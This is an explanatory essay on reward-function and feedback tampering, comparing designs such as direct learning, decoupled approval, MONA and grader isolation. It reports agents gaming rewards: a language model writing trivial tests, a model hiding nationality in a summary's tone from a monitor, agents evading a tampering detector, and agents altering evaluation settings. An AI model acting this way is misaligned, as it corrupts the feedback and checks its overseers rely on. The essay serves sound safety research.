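The agent's actions appear only in the second factor, where they help the agent learn which world it is in. They can't change which reward function is right in that world.

In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the learning is *uninfluenceable*. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent. In an in-between case, the two answers are independent and each career is equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the child can't shift the average result. The paper calls this *unriggable*, but it isn't safe enough. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward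 if its side wins. Beforehand, it can press a button that swaps the two rewards. The average reward function is the same either way, but the agent presses the button because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

The paper tested this in the gridworld where the banker's money is worth 10 and the doctor's stethoscope 1. It compared a Q-learning agent that adopts the first answer it hears with one that uses the answer the mother would give if asked. The rewards below are calculated with the mother's answer as the correct one.

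| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the middle case, the ordinary agent knows what answer it would get if it asked. If it doesn't ask, it values the money at 5 instead of 10, which is still more than a stethoscope is worth to it. The comparison was bound to favour the agent built around the mother, because the experimenters decided that she was right, but the ordinary agent's refusal to ask is bad by any standard.

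In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ as an unknown fact and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about it from the user's feedback. The agent can't tamper with $\Theta_*$ because $\Theta_*$ is not a program or a file. Under assumptions like those for current-RF optimisation, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

The weak point is the *likelihood*, the rule that gives the probability of each piece of feedback if the user wanted a given thing. Agents normally learn such rules by comparing predictions with outcomes, but no agent ever observes $\Theta_*$, so a designer has to supply the rule. A common choice assumes that users act more or less rationally to get what they want. That assumption fails when the agent has deceived or drugged the user. A bad likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction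 as noise, so the user loses control even if the agent never avoids them.

An agent can instead maximise a counterfactual reward function, the one the user *would* have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that note itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, writing its own note doesn't change what it has to maximise.

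The agent can learn from experience how the user responds, so no designer has to specify a likelihood here. But somebody has to choose a safe policy that hardly influences the user and still leads to useful feedback. The agent also has to predict how people would have behaved in situations that never occurred.

The most serious drawback is that the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. In the traffic example, no car would have blocked an on-ramp under a safe policy, so the user might never have thought to object. Online reward modelling is meant to collect such objections. *Pitfalls* acknowledges this conflict and states that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

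Everitt and Hutter suggest combining two designs in an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. This seems the best of the designs on paper, but it must meet the requirements of both uninfluenceable learning and TI-ignoring, and they warn that uninfluenceable learning can require a lot of computation.

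### The expert and the fool again

The expert-and-fool example allows a direct comparison of the redesigned agents. The user wants diamonds, the expert has just said so, and the fool says "rock" to everyone. In an episode with three states, the agents value their two plans as follows:

| Agent | Looking for diamonds twice | Asking the fool, then taking a rock | Why the rock is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
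| Standard | 0.5 | 1 | It isn't, because the fool's word is in force |
| Current-RF, TI-considering or TI-ignoring | 0.5 | 0 | The present function rewards diamonds |
| Direct learning | 0.5 | 0 | The fool's answer is no evidence of what the user wants |
| Counterfactual, with staying by the expert as the safe policy | 0.5 | 0 | The expert's answer would have stood |

Each redesign removes the motive completely, but the example makes current-RF optimisation look better than it is, because the agent starts with the right reward function. Suppose instead that the episode has 11 states and starts with the fool, who says "rock". Both current-RF agents then pick up ten rocks, and the user gets 0 from either. The TI-considering agent avoids the expert because the expert might change its goal. The TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to avoid the expert, but a visit would use up a step in which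 it could pick up a rock.

The other two agents still give each wish a probability of one half. Ten rocks are then worth $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ to them. If they visit the expert first, they have nine steps left, each worth 1 if the user wants rocks and 0.25 if the user wants diamonds:

$$9 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25) \approx 5.6.$$

So they visit the expert, and a user who wants diamonds gets 2.25 on average. The margin is narrow. With fewer than six states, they too would skip the expert, because the answer would not be worth the step needed to get it. An agent that values information may still value it too little to ask a user who was relying on being asked.

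A direct learner can still go wrong if its designer gives it the wrong likelihood. Suppose instead that the expert is right 90% of the time, and the designer wrongly tells the agent that the fool is just as reliable. The expert says "diamond", and the agent becomes 90% sure. Then it happens to meet the fool, who says "rock", and its confidence falls to 50%. It now values a rock at 0.5 and a search for a diamond at 0.125, so it gathers rocks, even though it did not try to bias anything. With the right likelihood, it would have stayed 90% sure, valued a search at 0.225 and a rock at 0.1, and searched for diamonds.

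### Approval for actions the agent doesn't take

The designs so far exist mainly as diagrams and toy examples. Kumar and colleagues built their simulated world of pushable blocks to see what trained agents do. They couldn't use it to test current-RF optimisation, because a pair of blocks can store one number but not a whole reward function. Several of the same researchers used the simulation to test a simpler idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

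The feedback in this method is *approval*, a supervisor's opinion of how good an action is, including its long-term effects. Because the supervisor has already considered those effects, the agent can maximise approval at each step without planning ahead. That alone doesn't stop an action from corrupting the approval it receives. In *decoupled* approval, the agent therefore draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

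Suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 100 to whatever feedback arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it takes sees 1 for honest work and 100 for tampering. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time gets the extra 100 half the time, whichever action it asks about. Feedback then averages 51 for honest work and 50 for tampering, so honest work still scores 1 higher.

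The proof for policy-gradient learning follows the same reasoning. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the corruption, which depends on the state that the *other* action leads to. The update multiplies the feedback by $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

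The last factor is zero, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The corruption therefore drops out.

In the main test, the agents moved through a 3D room collecting small apples worth 1 and could open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback sent.

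| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent disturbed them no more often. Much of the improvement came from shortsightedness. The ordinary approval agents didn't seek out the blocks, but when they came close to one while going after an apple, they picked it up and threw it or carried it around. Decoupling removed most of this behavior.

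This is the clearest evidence that changing an agent's incentives can work in a trained neural network, though the conditions were favourable. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the agents had a near-perfect supervisor. At the scale of these experiments, a human supervisor would have to judge roughly 100 million actions whose results nobody sees.

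The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer. A rater who approves of everything fits this assumption, but one who always says "rock" doesn't, because he raises the score of only one action. The paper calls the dangerous cases "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically for themselves. Persuasion can easily work this way. An assistant that convinces its user that flattery is kind will get better marks when it asks about flattery. Decoupled approval therefore handles an overwritten score or a rater who approves of everything much better than it handles a rater whose views have been changed, which is the central concern about feedback tampering.

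### Shortsighted training in language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, brought a related method to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent's training counts only the immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's estimate $r^A$ of how useful the action will be later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big(r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big).$$

Nothing that happens at later steps affects how the action is rewarded. Using the same causal diagrams as Everitt and Hutter, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its present reward and approval but not later ones, so it gains nothing by making the reward function easier for later steps.

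One experiment with MONA comes close to reward function tampering. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program, and its reward depended on how many of those tests the program passed. A language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them and little else. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on good hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests, although both models received the same feedback at each step.

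In a second test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data made nationality useful for the decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, nationality stopped affecting the decisions.

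Hacking returned when the experimenters replaced the overseer's judgement with outcomes. They let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval. The model in training quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, and a developer who bases it on outcomes to make it more accurate again allows the hacking that MONA was meant to prevent.

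The experiments were small. Each language-model episode had two steps, and in the programming test the experimenters told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for learning. MONA also leaves the motive for any exploit that earns reward immediately, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of the model's own tests in a single step or flattering the person who is about to rate its answer. It removes the motive only for slow tampering of both forms, such as securing the grading server for later or training a rater to be lenient. Shortsighted objectives can also fail for reasons outside their formula, as when population-based training led shortsighted recommenders to benefit from their earlier influence on viewers.

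MONA also limits performance. A MONA agent won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't recognise as good, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that one would have found AlphaGo's 37th move. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems and would improve monitoring first.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. The test uses another gridworld from the original MONA work, in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and collect the reward for two. Blocking the camera is input tampering, but the experiment tests the same training method. In the original results, an agent trained with ordinary learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. An agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no hacking, but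 the agent did its task in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that has barely learned anything is unlikely to discover a two-stage trick. The result leaves open whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

Anthropic's two partial remedies for language models are training against flattery and telling the model that exploits are acceptable. Neither removes the reward for tampering. The language-model evidence for removing that reward comes from two-step tasks and a model from 2024, so it only weakly supports claims about agents that now work for hours.

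### Isolating the grader

Developers can also remove the agent's opportunities to tamper without changing its motives. They can run the tests on another machine, make the reward code read-only, hide the scoring function and discard any result whose grader has changed. If this works, the agent's actions cannot affect the reward code, and an agent of any design has nothing to gain by trying. Kumar and colleagues regard many present uses of reinforcement learning as secure in this sense, including robots whose rewards are computed by machines outside their reach.

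Unlike redesigned objectives, isolation doesn't depend on why an agent would tamper. Current-RF optimisation helps only if the trained agent actually plans according to the specified objective. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes an incentive from training but doesn't guarantee that the resulting model won't hack for other reasons. A locked test file prevents tampering whether a model is seeking reward, acting on a bad habit or exploring clumsily. For simple learners, distance alone can be enough. When the blocks in the simulated world were too far from the apples, the agents never discovered that they could tamper, and the experimenters had to move the blocks closer.

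Isolation is a good remedy for wireheading but a partial one for feedback tampering. Freezing the reward model would end the agent's influence on it, but would also end the user's corrections. If the corrections continue, developers can reduce the agent's influence by hiding its identity, using several raters or keeping the raters away from the agent's users, but they can't eliminate it.

Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, since "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". When tampering yields far more reward than doing the intended task, even a defence that stops nearly every attempt can leave an incentive to try, and a more capable agent succeeds more often against the same defence. The defender also has to block every way of tampering, including ones nobody has thought of.

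*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* reports an experiment in which a defence failed in this way. The experimenters trained a network to recognise tampering, and when tested on a new agent, it detected every episode in which tampering occurred. They then penalised a standard agent whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector's confidence was high. The agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without the detector, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without triggering an early end.

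OpenAI's incidents of July 2026 are further evidence against relying on isolation, since supposedly isolated agents changed the company's evaluation settings. They don't prove that isolation must fail, because a better-built system might have contained the agents, and OpenAI has since tightened its containment. But the incidents involved existing agents and happened years after the warning, at a company with strong reasons to prevent them.

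The detector would have been more useful if the experimenters had kept it out of the reward. An agent that is never penalized by a detector has no training pressure to evade it, and developers can still refuse to release any model the detector flags. The paper recommends combining detection with an objective that doesn't reward whatever the detector misses. Each part then has less to do, because the detector has to hold up only against agents with little to gain from evading it, and the objective has to deal only with the influence that no safeguard can remove.
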